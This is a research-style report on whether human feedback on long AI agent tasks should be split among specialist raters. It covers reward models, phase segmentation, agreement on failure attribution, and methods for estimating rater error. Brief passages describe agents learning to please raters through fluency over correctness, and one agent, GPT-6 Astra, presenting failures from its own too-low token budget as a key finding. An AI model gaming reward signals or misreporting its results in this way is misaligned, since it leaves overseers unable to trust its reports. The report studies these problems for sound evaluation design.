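# Splitting human feedback on long AI agent tasks among specialist raters

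## Why one rater may not be able to judge a long agent task

Developers train and test AI systems using human feedback, meaning people's judgments of what a system has done. Collecting feedback on a chatbot's answer to one question is simple, because a person can score the answer or pick the better of two. It is harder for an AI agent, which carries out a task through many actions of its own, using tools such as a search engine or a programming environment and reacting to the results. For a single request, an agent may search the scientific literature, design an experiment, write code to analyse the data and write up the findings, and few people can judge all of those well.

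An obvious remedy is to divide the judging so that each rater gets only one phase of the work, meaning a stretch or strand of it that calls for one kind of skill. A specialist is a rater who is competent in one phase and judges only that phase. A generalist judges everything, without deep skill in every part. Specialists would not necessarily do better, because a piece of work can look sound in every part and still be wrong.

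### How human judgments train an AI system

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, set out its usual form. It starts from trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task: the instructions, every action the agent took, what each tool returned, and the output. Raters see trajectories in pairs and say which of the two they prefer. From these choices developers fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a trajectory and puts out a number, r, for how good it is. A formula links the numbers to the choices:

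P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If trajectories A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring trajectory a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Fuller versions multiply the score, r, by a factor for the rater's reliability. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The agent then practises on tasks, the reward model scores its attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

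Some projects ask raters for a score on a scale instead of a comparison, and train the reward model to predict that score. Developers don't need a reward model for testing, because they can average the scores or count how often one system beats another.

A reward model learns raters' mistakes along with their knowledge. Suppose most raters prefer a fluent report built on the wrong statistical test to a clumsy one built on the right test, because they notice the prose but not the error. The reward model will then put fluency above correctness, and the agent will learn to do the same. Daniels-Koch and Freedman object that RLHF methods treat all feedback as if it came from a single person, even though a rater may know a lot about one component of a task and very little about the next. They call this the expertise problem, and in 2022 they already expected developers to use RLHF on "increasingly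 complex and compound tasks", where the problem would cause trouble.

Some agent work hardly needs raters because a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in two such areas, coding and mathematics. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Developers most need human judgment for tasks of this second kind.

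### Judging the outcome and judging the process

Raters give outcome feedback on the final product, such as whether a report is correct or useful. They give process feedback on the actions that led to it, noting for example that the search missed the main paper, the code is fine, or the statistical test does not suit the data. Outcome feedback is cheaper to collect and stays close to what the user wanted, but one verdict has to cover everything the agent did. A choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, whether they have five steps or five hundred.

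Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks. In both training and testing, they found that signals based only on the outcome become less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by adding signals for individual steps. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven leading models on 36 long research and development tasks. Because a final score does not show where a run did well or badly, they separately measured how the model framed a solution, carried it out and used the results in each run.

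Process feedback has its own problems. If developers train and test agents with process signals that rest on the same idea of progress, both can be wrong together and the test will not reveal it. Chen and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. Judging every step is also slow. *DynSTEER* (2026) presents a framework for reviewing agents stage by stage. It argues that judging the whole trajectory at once is too coarse to pin down a concrete failure, while scoring single steps is noisy and expensive. Stage-by-stage review improved the power to tell runs apart by over 85% compared with whole-trajectory evaluation. This supports judging by phases but does not yet support using several judges, since one person can give a separate verdict on each phase.

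### How long and how mixed the tasks have become

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents are much better at some kinds of work than at others. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, in the company's November figures, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs a finished model.

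For a rater, this unevenness may matter more than the length. An agent that did one part of a task well may have botched the next, so a rater who understands only the first part has little basis for judging the rest. Task length is itself disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks give a task length 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own internal work. But even modest tasks leave a lot to read. *AgentPProf* (2026) uses 405 recorded attempts at coding tasks, in which human annotators had marked 2,948 stages across 20,866 operations. That averages about 52 operations and seven stages per attempt, which the paper classes as short to medium.

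Judges can easily miss a crucial detail in a long record. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test of AI judges on long computer-use tasks, found that a judge may confirm that the requested output exists but overlook the one action that makes the attempt unacceptable. Such errors harm training because accepting a bad attempt adds a bad example to the training data, while rejecting a good one discards a useful example. The judges in that test were AI systems, so the finding applies to people only by analogy, though a tired human reader seems likely to make the same mistake.

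There is also evidence that one person can do useful work on a very long task. In *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked with AI research tasks that take hours or days and run from experimental design through coding and debugging to the analysis of results. Having experts record every action in such tasks is too expensive, and learning from outcomes alone often fails because successful attempts are rare. Instead, they had annotators check on the agent occasionally and give technical or strategic advice only when it went off course. A person could keep this up for over 30 hours. A model trained on the results did more than 50% better than the untrained model, and 28% better than a version trained without the human guidance.

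This result is only indirect evidence about whether one rater can judge a long task, because noticing that an agent has lost its way is easier than confirming that every part of its work is right. All the tasks also came from AI research, where one person may well know every phase. When a task spans several professions, extra time will help a lone rater with its length, but it will not give a biochemist the expertise to judge the statistics.

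### An invented example

The following case is invented. A researcher asks an agent whether a certain compound inhibits a certain enzyme, which means that it slows the reaction the enzyme drives. The agent works in five phases:

1. It searches the literature for what is known about the enzyme and similar compounds.
2. It writes an assay protocol, the laboratory recipe for measuring the enzyme's activity at a series of concentrations of the compound. An automated laboratory carries it out.
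3. It writes code to analyse the readings.
4. It does the statistics, estimating the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity and how uncertain that estimate is.
5. It writes the report.

The protocol records the concentrations in micromolar (millionths of a mole per litre), but the code reads the same numbers as nanomolar (billionths). If the compound halves the enzyme's activity at 5 micromolar, the report will give 5 nanomolar, and a weak inhibitor will look a thousand times stronger than it is.

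Now five specialists each judge one phase. A research librarian finds the search thorough. An enzymologist confirms that the protocol is correct. A programmer finds that the code runs, passes its tests and uses nanomolar consistently. A statistician finds that the curve fits the data well. It would fit equally well with the right units, because it depends only on the ratio of each concentration to the halving concentration, and a thousandfold error in both cancels out. The last specialist confirms that the report matches the statistics. All five approve their phases, but the result is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

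The fault is at a handoff, the point where one phase's output becomes another's input. It is a cross-phase error, which someone can find only by comparing two phases, and nobody was assigned to do that. A generalist with the whole trajectory would at least have had both units available, but might still not have noticed them.

Something similar happened in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which gave leading models real tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set too low a token budget (a cap on the text they could use), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do.

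A rater who saw only the write-up would have read an interesting result, but a specialist who knew how much text such models need could have spotted the low budget from the setup alone. An enzymologist who reads only the protocol, however, could not catch the unit error.

### What is being split

Dividing the judging is different from dividing the work. In the enzyme study, one agent does all five phases and only the raters specialise. A developer could instead have five agents do one phase each and ask one person to judge the result. Much of what is known about divided labour concerns people who each do part of the work. When five people write a section each, the sections may clash because no writer saw the others. The agent in the enzyme study could see the whole study and still made it inconsistent, and its raters only had to detect the clash. Lessons from divided work therefore apply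 at most partly to divided judging.

Splitting by phase also differs from splitting by quality, in which each rater reads the whole trajectory, from the search to the report, and judges one quality, such as style or safety. A rater for factual accuracy would see both the protocol and the code, and could in principle catch the mismatch in units. But that rater would have to understand both enzyme assays and programming, and splitting by phase is meant to spare raters from needing both kinds of expertise.

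Developers have also matched raters to subjects. Daniels-Koch and Freedman mention an earlier project in which some raters specialised in summaries of Reddit posts and others in summaries of CNN stories. Each rater still judged a complete summary, so the developers did not have to combine partial judgments.

### The argument for splitting

The case for giving each phase to its own specialist rests on five premises:

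1. The work divides into phases.
2. Raters' competence differs between phases by enough to matter.
3. Whoever assigns the raters can tell in advance who is competent at what.
4. A rater can judge a phase from its own record and a little context.
5. The phase verdicts combine into a sound verdict on the whole.

Therefore, splitting gives better feedback than one generalist would at the same cost.

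The enzyme study is an invented example, designed to divide neatly into phases. Real agents return to earlier phases. A failed analysis may lead the agent to revise the protocol, and then it is hard to say where one phase ends, or whether two people would divide the task at the same point.

The premise about competence holds only if a generalist would miss faults in, say, an enzyme protocol that an enzymologist would catch, and miss them often enough to justify paying the enzymologist. The enzymologist's greater knowledge of enzymes is not enough by itself, because some faults, such as an empty results file, take no expertise to spot.

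Daniels-Koch and Freedman found that sending each comparison to the most reliable rater improved training considerably, but their raters were simulated and the algorithm knew exactly how reliable each one was. They concede that no project with human raters has that information, so such a project would have to estimate each rater's competence.

The unit error undermines one of the last two premises, depending on what counts as a little context. If the programmer gets the protocol's table of concentrations along with the code, the mismatch is visible within one phase and the programmer can reject the code. If not, the programmer's approval is reasonable given the evidence supplied, and the failure comes from treating five approvals as approval of the whole. More context makes the verdicts easier to combine, but it also makes each specialist read more outside their own field, and with enough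 of it they are all working as generalists again.

The consequences also depend on which premise fails. If raters' competence hardly differs between phases, or if nobody can tell who is competent, splitting mostly wastes money. If a phase can't be understood on its own, or if the verdicts on the phases don't combine into a sound verdict on the whole task, splitting can do harm, because five expert approvals look more reassuring than one amateur's. In training, the agent would receive full reward for the study with the wrong units.

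Five specialists who each read a fifth of a trajectory spend about as many hours reading in total as one generalist who reads all of it. But specialists usually charge more, and each also needs time to take in the context. For the same money, a developer might get two or three generalists who each read the whole trajectory independently, so a fair test would compare the specialists with them.

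## What counts as a phase, and whether people agree where a fault lies

Splitting feedback among specialists depends on the work dividing into phases. A developer can cut any trajectory into pieces, but the cuts are useful only if other people would make roughly the same ones and each piece calls for mainly one kind of expertise. People also need to be able to tell which piece contains a fault. Otherwise, the phase verdicts may reward the phase that failed and punish a sound one.

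### Three ways to cut a trajectory

A cut by time divides the record into consecutive stretches, such as steps 1 to 40 and steps 41 to 75. A cut by skill groups the steps by the expertise needed to judge them, so one rater may get steps from all over the record. A cut by artefact divides the record by what the agent produced, such as the protocol, the analysis code and the report.

If the agent in the enzyme study works straight through from search to report, cutting the task by time, by skill or by artefact gives nearly the same phases. But suppose the first readings show the enzyme still more than half active at the highest concentration, so the agent goes back, adds higher concentrations to the protocol and has the laboratory repeat the assay before continuing the analysis. If the task is cut by time, the revised protocol falls in the middle of the analysis, where a programmer will judge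 it. If it is cut by skill, the enzymologist judges the revised protocol along with the original. The statistician also judges some steps that look like laboratory work, because the number and spacing of the concentrations affect how precise the final estimate can be. If it is cut by artefact, the protocol stays in one piece, but all that remains of the literature search is a list of references in the report.

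How the task is split also affects who could catch the unit error. If it is split by time or by artefact, the protocol and the code go to different raters, and neither sees the mismatch. If it is split by skill, the enzymologist might also get the line of code that sets the unit for the concentrations, and would then have both halves of the error. But somebody has to notice that this line needs an enzymologist, and anyone who reads the record that closely has already done much of the judging.

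In software crowdsourcing, companies hand out pieces of a project to workers online and usually base small tasks on the artefact. *Impact of Task Cycle Pattern on Project Success in Software Crowdsourcing* (Saremi, Lotfalian Saremi and colleagues, 2021) notes that the artefact gives workers some natural boundaries, though a project may also need to define new ones.

### How coding agents scatter their work

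Published schemes for coding agents mostly label the kind of activity, which is close to dividing the work by skill. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) labels each turn of a bug-fixing run as locating the relevant code, reproducing the fault, fixing it, verifying the fix, or other work. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses fixed text-matching rules to assign 13 finer codes based on the commands and their results.

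Agents move back and forth between these activities. In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an AI critic that comments on coding agents while they work. They grouped its comments into five stages, from searching to submitting, but let the critic make any kind of comment at any point because agents often return to earlier stages.

Work on a single problem can be spread across several kinds of operation. *AgentPProf* describes three attempts at setting up a server for deploying code, all of which failed to deliver a working password login. The agents spent 105 operations on the login problem. Of these, 39% were running commands, 22% were version control, 19% were edits and 12% were inspections, with searches and installations making up the rest. A rater who judged only the editing would have seen about 20 operations, and could hardly have told that the agents kept retrying variants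 of one method instead of fixing the credentials.

The same command can also belong to different phases. *Timeline-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that edit video, sorts every action in 896 runs into phases such as planning, building and verifying. Building a file counts as repair if the agent has just checked an earlier version of it, and a command that fits several phases goes to whichever comes latest in a fixed order. Rules like these give consistent results only because someone chose a tie-break, and a different tie-break would send some of the work to different raters.

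Wei (2026), in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, points out that a search or a test run can be decisive under one explanation of a bug and irrelevant under another. Wei therefore defines a phase as the stretch in which the agent pursues one hypothesis, and has the agent declare each hypothesis as it adopts it. The declarations made up about a tenth of what the agents wrote. An annotator who couldn't see them matched 24 of 40 boundaries, while random placement would have matched 11.5. These phases follow the agent's reasoning, but each one mixes reading, editing and testing, so they are little help to a developer who wants a different expert for each activity.

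### Independent and dependent pieces

Saremi and colleagues, citing Jiang and Matsubara (2014), distinguish two kinds of decomposition. In horizontal decomposition, workers can complete the pieces independently. In vertical decomposition, each piece takes the previous one's output as its input, so its quality depends on the earlier work as well as the worker's own effort.

In the enzyme study, the searches for papers on the enzyme and for papers on similar compounds are roughly horizontal. Two librarians could judge one search each, and a poor search on the compounds would not spoil the search on the enzyme. The protocol, code, statistics and report form a vertical chain.

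A rater's approval means less in a vertical chain. The statistician in the enzyme study could confirm that the curve suited the data supplied, but not that the estimated concentration was right. A developer who has different raters judge parts of such a chain should at least tell them whether to confirm that a step was done properly given its inputs or that its result is right.

### Where people place a fault

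Several research groups have asked people to find where a failure began in an agent's record. They mostly wanted reference answers for testing automatic debuggers, but their results also show how much people agree.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from five sources that include software repair, travel planning and web tasks. Its 22 annotators, master's and doctoral students in computer science, typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run. For each run they named the responsible role, such as the planner or the agent in charge of accommodation, and the root step. The root step is the earliest one to introduce an error that matters to the failure and is still unrepaired at the end. If the recipient of an instruction carries out an error it already contains, the root step is the instruction. If the recipient departs from a sound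 instruction, the root step is the recipient's own.

One of the travel runs closely resembles the unit error. An agent planning a three-day trip on a $1,200 budget recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later steps checked the budget, and one corrected a different sum, but the hotel stayed at $317 instead of $634. Flights cost $596, so flights and hotel alone exceeded the budget. The reference answer is step 73, where the agent recorded the first wrong price, but an annotator who named step 74, where the hotel the agent finally chose appears, would also have understood the failure.

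More than one person labelled 294 of the runs, which gave 310 pairs of annotators to compare. The two annotators blamed the same role in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%. Small differences, such as step 73 against step 74, explain only a minority of the disagreements about steps. Allowing a difference of up to five steps raises agreement to 50.3%, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. The median distance was zero when annotators blamed the same role and 42 steps when they blamed different roles, which suggests that annotators who disagreed about the role had different accounts of what went wrong.

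If each run has a single true root cause, at least one annotator must be wrong whenever two disagree. On that assumption, at least 30% of the individual step labels and at least 17% of the role labels were wrong. A reward based on one person's label would often go to the wrong step or role.

Roles are the closest thing to phases in this study, since many of them match a kind of work, but a third of the pairs would have sent the complaint to different parts of the system. The log doesn't always identify the part at fault either. In one software run, the root step is logged under the computer terminal's name, but it relays a report from another agent, and that agent is the one at fault in the reference answer. The median root step came 48 steps before the end, so a rater who reads only the last phase may never see it.

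### Studies with higher agreement

Other studies report much better agreement, mostly as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more people.

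*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents in a command-line terminal. Two people labelled each run with the decisive error (the point after which the agent never recovered), the first visible sign of trouble, and the cause. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. Half of the runs had gone wrong by step 7, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16.

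In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 400 failed customer-service runs and a smaller set of long coding runs. The annotators named the critical step and the phase in which the error arose: planning, reasoning, action, observation or verification.

| Study and type of run | Mean steps | Model output the annotators saw | Agreement on the step | Agreement on role, cause or phase |
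|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, mixed tasks | 156 | Neutral summaries | 40.3% | Role: 66.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues, terminal coding | 42 | Draft labels from one model | Weighted kappa of at least 0.94 | Cause: kappa 0.83 |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 29 | Draft labels from three models | 91.2% (kappa 0.91) | Phase: 84.0% (kappa 0.73) |
| Qi and colleagues, long coding runs | 120 | Draft labels from three models | 66.7% (kappa 0.67) | Phase: 61.8% (kappa 0.42) |

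A rough conversion puts the role figure from *LongRCA Bench* on the same scale. Someone who always named the most common role for each source would match the final answers about 40% of the time, so two annotators would probably agree by chance no more often than that. Kappa for roles therefore lies between 0.43 and 0.66, below the whole range that Zhao and colleagues report.

In both of Qi and colleagues' sets, people agreed less about the phase than about the step, although there were only five phases. Some people must have picked the same step but disagreed about whether it was, say, a planning mistake or a reasoning mistake.

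### What may explain the gap

The studies define the decisive error differently. Zhang and colleagues define it as the earliest relevant error that stays unrepaired. For Zhao and colleagues, it is the error that, in hindsight, settled the outcome, which need not be the first. Qi and colleagues look for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, uses the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. In the enzyme study, the agent makes the unit error when it writes the code, but failure becomes inevitable only when it hands in the report, because any check before then could have saved the result.

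Annotators within one study share a definition, but they can still disagree when it is hard to apply. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, object that annotators can't verify that correcting a step would have rescued the run, because they can't rerun the agent from that point. They add that several errors may cause a failure together, so they label a set of contributing steps instead of one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps several annotators' views of each run, on the grounds that people can reasonably disagree if they assume different strategies were correct. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, accept any step within a short span around the critical one.

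Run length also affects agreement. The failed runs in *Failure as a Process* had a median of 27 steps, which limits how far apart two annotators can be, and the weighted kappa for the timing labels counts near misses as partial agreement. Qi and colleagues followed the same procedure on short and long runs, and kappa for the step fell from 0.91 to 0.67, though the tasks also changed. The fall would have been steeper if they had not dropped 24 of their 110 coding runs in which no two annotators chose the same step. Including those runs lowers pairwise agreement from 66.7% to about 52%, not far above the *LongRCA Bench* figure.

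Long runs also contain more mistakes. In a pilot study of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted 381 local errors, an average of between seven and eight per run, and the number rose with length. The agent later repaired 62% of the 331 that were not the critical error. A specialist who sees only one phase can't tell whether the agent fixed a fault in a later one. Even on the simpler question of whether a given step was wrong, kappa was only 0.54.

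Draft labels may also have affected how much annotators agreed. For *Failure as a Process*, the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a first set of labels with supporting evidence, and the annotators then checked them against the record. Two people who start from the same draft may agree partly because both accepted it. Qi and colleagues showed their annotators drafts from three models. Each model's choice matched the final label between 31% and 77% of the time, so the annotators did not simply copy one model, though the drafts may still have narrowed their choice. The annotators for *LongRCA Bench* saw only summaries of what had happened, with no opinion about the cause, and they agreed least. Neither team that supplied drafts measured how much the drafts raised agreement.

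*Seeing the Whole Elephant* falls in between. Its three annotators had all built and debugged systems of this kind for at least a year. Before any discussion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step. The lower figures are probably the better guide for a developer whose raters must judge long runs without a draft.

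### How people divide a film

Psychologists have long studied how people find boundaries in activity, using a task that dates back to Newtson and was later taken up by researchers such as Zacks and Tversky. People watch a film and press a key whenever one natural and meaningful unit of activity ends and another begins (*Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity*). To score agreement, researchers typically divide the film into one-second bins, calculate the share of viewers who pressed the key in each bin, and correlate each person's presses with those shares. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* describes this scoring method, including a rescaling that corrects for how often each person pressed.

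Viewers agree fairly well on where event boundaries fall. *Aging alters neural activity at event boundaries in the hippocampus* reports agreement of 0.73 among younger adults and 0.69 among older ones, in groups of 14. Of the 12 boundaries on which earlier viewers had agreed most, these participants marked 82% to 86%. For animated maps, which are less familiar than everyday activity, *Dynamic data visualizations as events* reports agreement of 0.64 and 0.61 in two groups. The agreement scores are correlations, so they are not comparable with kappa.

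People differ much more over how finely to divide. Viewers of the maps pressed the key 11 times per map on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 10. But coarse and fine divisions tend to line up in time, according to *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, and other people give higher strength ratings to the boundaries that more viewers mark. If the same holds for trajectories, a few large phases will be more stable than many small ones.

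Expertise may change where people mark the boundaries between phases. In *Expert Event Segmentation of Dance Is Genre-Specific and Primes Verbal Memory*, dancers trained in Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian form, at first marked fewer boundaries in their own genre than other dancers did, but ballet dancers watching ballet showed no such difference. An enzymologist might therefore divide a protocol differently from the person who assigns the raters, though one mixed result about dance is weak evidence for this. Films are also easier to divide than agents' records, because a viewer only has to mark when the activity changes, while parts of a single activity may be scattered throughout an agent's record.

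### Which cuts are stable enough to route on

Routing, or deciding which rater judges which piece, can safely be based on artefacts, because two people are unlikely to disagree about which file is the protocol. But judging an artefact may take several skills, as with a report that contains statistics, and a fault can lie between two artefacts, as the unit error does.

Long stretches of time also look usable as phases when an obvious event separates them, such as the laboratory returning its readings. A model could mark the boundaries. The segmenter in *AgentPProf*, which looks for points where the agent's task changes, scored 0.764 against human-marked stages on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while grouping by raw action type scored 0.541. Both scores are based on one set of human labels, so they do not measure how well two people would agree.

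Labels such as planning and reasoning are a poor basis for deciding which specialist should rate which part of a run. Annotators applied them inconsistently on long coding runs, and they don't match any profession, since enzymologists and programmers both plan and reason. Labels based on the type of command are more consistent because a program assigns them, but when a run alternates between types, they would split a single problem among several raters.

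Splitting feedback among specialists requires dividing a run by the skill needed to judge each part, and this kind of division has the least direct evidence behind it. The annotators in these studies identified where a run went wrong and whose fault it was, but did not have to decide which profession should judge each part. Most of the runs they read were computer tasks that one technically trained person could follow from start to finish.

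## How much raters differ in competence, and how it is measured

Whether specialists are worth their cost depends on how much raters differ in competence. Competence here means how reliably a rater's judgments of a given kind of work match its real quality. Researchers seldom know the real quality, so they mostly measure how much raters agree, but raters can disagree for reasons unrelated to skill.

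### Why two raters disagree

Two raters may give the enzyme study's protocol different scores for several reasons. One may lack the competence to see that the specified temperature would destroy the enzyme, or may know this but miss the error by skimming the page, which is a lapse in diligence. Even if both read and understood the protocol, they may differ in taste, because one likes a terse recipe and the other a detailed one, or in values, if one objects to extracting the enzyme from animals.

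Only a gap in competence calls for a different specialist. A careless rater needs more time, better pay or attention checks, and experts can be careless too. For differences in taste, the developer can write stricter instructions or average the scores. For differences in values, somebody has to decide whose values count. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) model raters who want the same thing but judge it with different reliability. They leave conflicts of values to social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences. They also note that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in well-known RLHF projects, though all four causes could have contributed to that disagreement.

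The causes are hard to separate in practice. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes workers' skills from their motivation, and lists deliberate cheating as another problem. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses from AI assistants, and each worker agreed only weakly with the average of the others (alpha 0.32). The researchers suspected that the workers knew too little or spent too little time, but couldn't tell which. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) attributes low agreement among student annotators to their level of English, interest in the work and fatigue.

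A developer could partly separate competence from diligence by planting faults in the work being rated. A rater who misses an empty results file was probably not paying attention, while one who catches it but approves a temperature that destroys the enzyme probably lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Its example was compiling patient records. Each rater gets a table showing the probability of each verdict for each possible truth. If the only verdicts are "sound" and "faulty", the table can be summarized by two error rates, how often the rater rejects sound work and how often they pass faulty work.

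With the right answers, a developer could count each rater's errors. With the error rates, the developer could work out the most probable answers. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations. In this invented example, three raters judge ten protocols:

| Number of protocols | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
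| 3 | sound | sound | sound | sound |
| 2 | faulty | faulty | sound | faulty |
| 2 | faulty | sound | faulty | faulty |
| 1 | sound | faulty | sound | sound |
| 1 | sound | sound | faulty | sound |
| 1 | faulty | sound | sound | sound |

1. Take the majority verdict as the truth for now. Six protocols are sound and four are faulty.
2. Count each rater's errors. A rejected one of the six sound protocols and caught all four faulty ones. B and C each rejected one of the six and caught only two of the four.
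3. Use these rates to recalculate the chance that each protocol is faulty. For the last one, which only A rejected, multiply the share of protocols in each state by the chance of the three verdicts:
   - sound: 0.6 × 1/6 × 5/6 × 5/6 = 0.069
   - faulty: 0.4 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.100

The chance that it is faulty is 0.100 / (0.069 + 0.100), or 59%.
4. Go back to step 2, counting that protocol as 59% faulty and 41% sound, and treating the others the same way.

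After one round, A's lone objection outweighs the other two verdicts. A second round raises the estimated chance that A is right to 71%, and with further rounds it approaches 100% while A's estimated error rate falls towards zero. Ten protocols are too few to justify that much confidence in any rater, so a real project would need many more, or a version of the method that assumes from the start that every rater makes some errors.

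The method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. A gains credit in the example because another rater usually agreed with A's rejections. If B and C shared a misconception, they would agree with each other, and the method could mark A down even though A was right.

### Hard items and uneven skills

In Dawid and Skene's model, a rater is as likely to miss a glaring fault as a subtle one. A rater who happens to receive the hardest protocols will therefore look less competent than they are. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a number for each item's difficulty:

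P(correct verdict) = 1 / [1 + exp(−ability × easiness)]

A rater with ability 2 gives the right verdict 88% of the time on an item with easiness 1, but only 62% of the time when easiness is 0.25. A rater with negative ability tends to give the wrong answer, perhaps on purpose.

If ability is a single number, a rater who is good at judging protocols is still treated as good at judging code. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder et al., 2010) described each rater and each item by several numbers, so a rater can be strong on one kind of item and weak on another. *Modeling annotator expertise* (Yan, 2010) also let accuracy depend on the item, and found that expertise varies within real tasks. Splitting by phase relies on this variation, but estimating it takes more data. Twenty raters need 20 tables of error rates if each rater's skill is the same in all five phases, and 100 if it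 differs between phases.

### Errors in comparing two attempts

For raters who choose between two attempts, RLHF researchers mostly use the Boltzmann model, which adds a factor for the rater's reliability, β, to the formula for fitting reward models:

P(rater prefers the better attempt) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × gap)]

The gap is the difference in true quality between the two attempts. If the gap is 1, a rater with β of 3 picks the better attempt 95% of the time, and a rater with β of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The weaker rater would need a gap of 6 to reach 95%. If the gap is only 0.2, the figures drop to 65% and 52%. The stronger rater is therefore most useful when the gap is moderate, since both raters nearly guess on very close pairs and get very unequal pairs right.

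A low β can reflect ignorance or inattention, and the formula does not distinguish between them. It also treats mistakes as random, so a rater is never more likely to choose the worse attempt than the better one. But someone who is drawn to fluent prose may consistently choose the worse report. A comparison can also be hard when the gap in quality is large. The unit error in the enzyme study ruins the result, yet a rater could easily overlook it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β vary with the pair being compared, which allows for specialised knowledge but not for a consistent preference for the worse attempt.

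### Specialists and non-specialists on the same work

Several studies had experts and crowdworkers judge the same material. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed scores for 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For each of these four qualities, the correlation between the experts' average score and the crowdworkers' was between 0.006 and 0.072, which is practically no relationship.

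Each crowdworker's scores correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Their scores varied with the article being summarised but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, whereas the experts' scores differed between systems. On the same four qualities, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that agreement between crowd and experts was close to zero for coherence and relevance, and worse than chance for consistency and fluency.

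This is a problem for any method that infers competence from agreement. If Dawid and Skene's algorithm were run on all eight raters' scores without labels for the experts, it might well give more weight to the five who agreed with one another. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second, and their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd rated only once, without seeing one another's scores, so the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise.

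Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations in which one person offers another support. Across 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and the crowd. (The paper's discussion puts the second figure at 0.20, but its results for the individual questions give 0.33.) The gap depended heavily on the question:

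| What raters judged | Kappa between pairs of experts | Kappa between experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Attempts to explore the person's feelings | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Whether the person would feel understood | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Relevance of the response | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Warmth and concern | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.70 |

On relevance and warmth, the crowd matched the experts about as well as the experts matched one another, or better. On the other qualities the crowd matched them less well, and neither an hour of training nor averaging several workers' scores closed the gap. Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from some of the people who had asked for support. On six questions about how the response made them feel, these recipients agreed more with the crowd (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts (0.11). The crowd and the recipients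 may both have been generous. The experts may also have been applying a professional standard that the recipients did not share, in which case the disagreement was partly about values.

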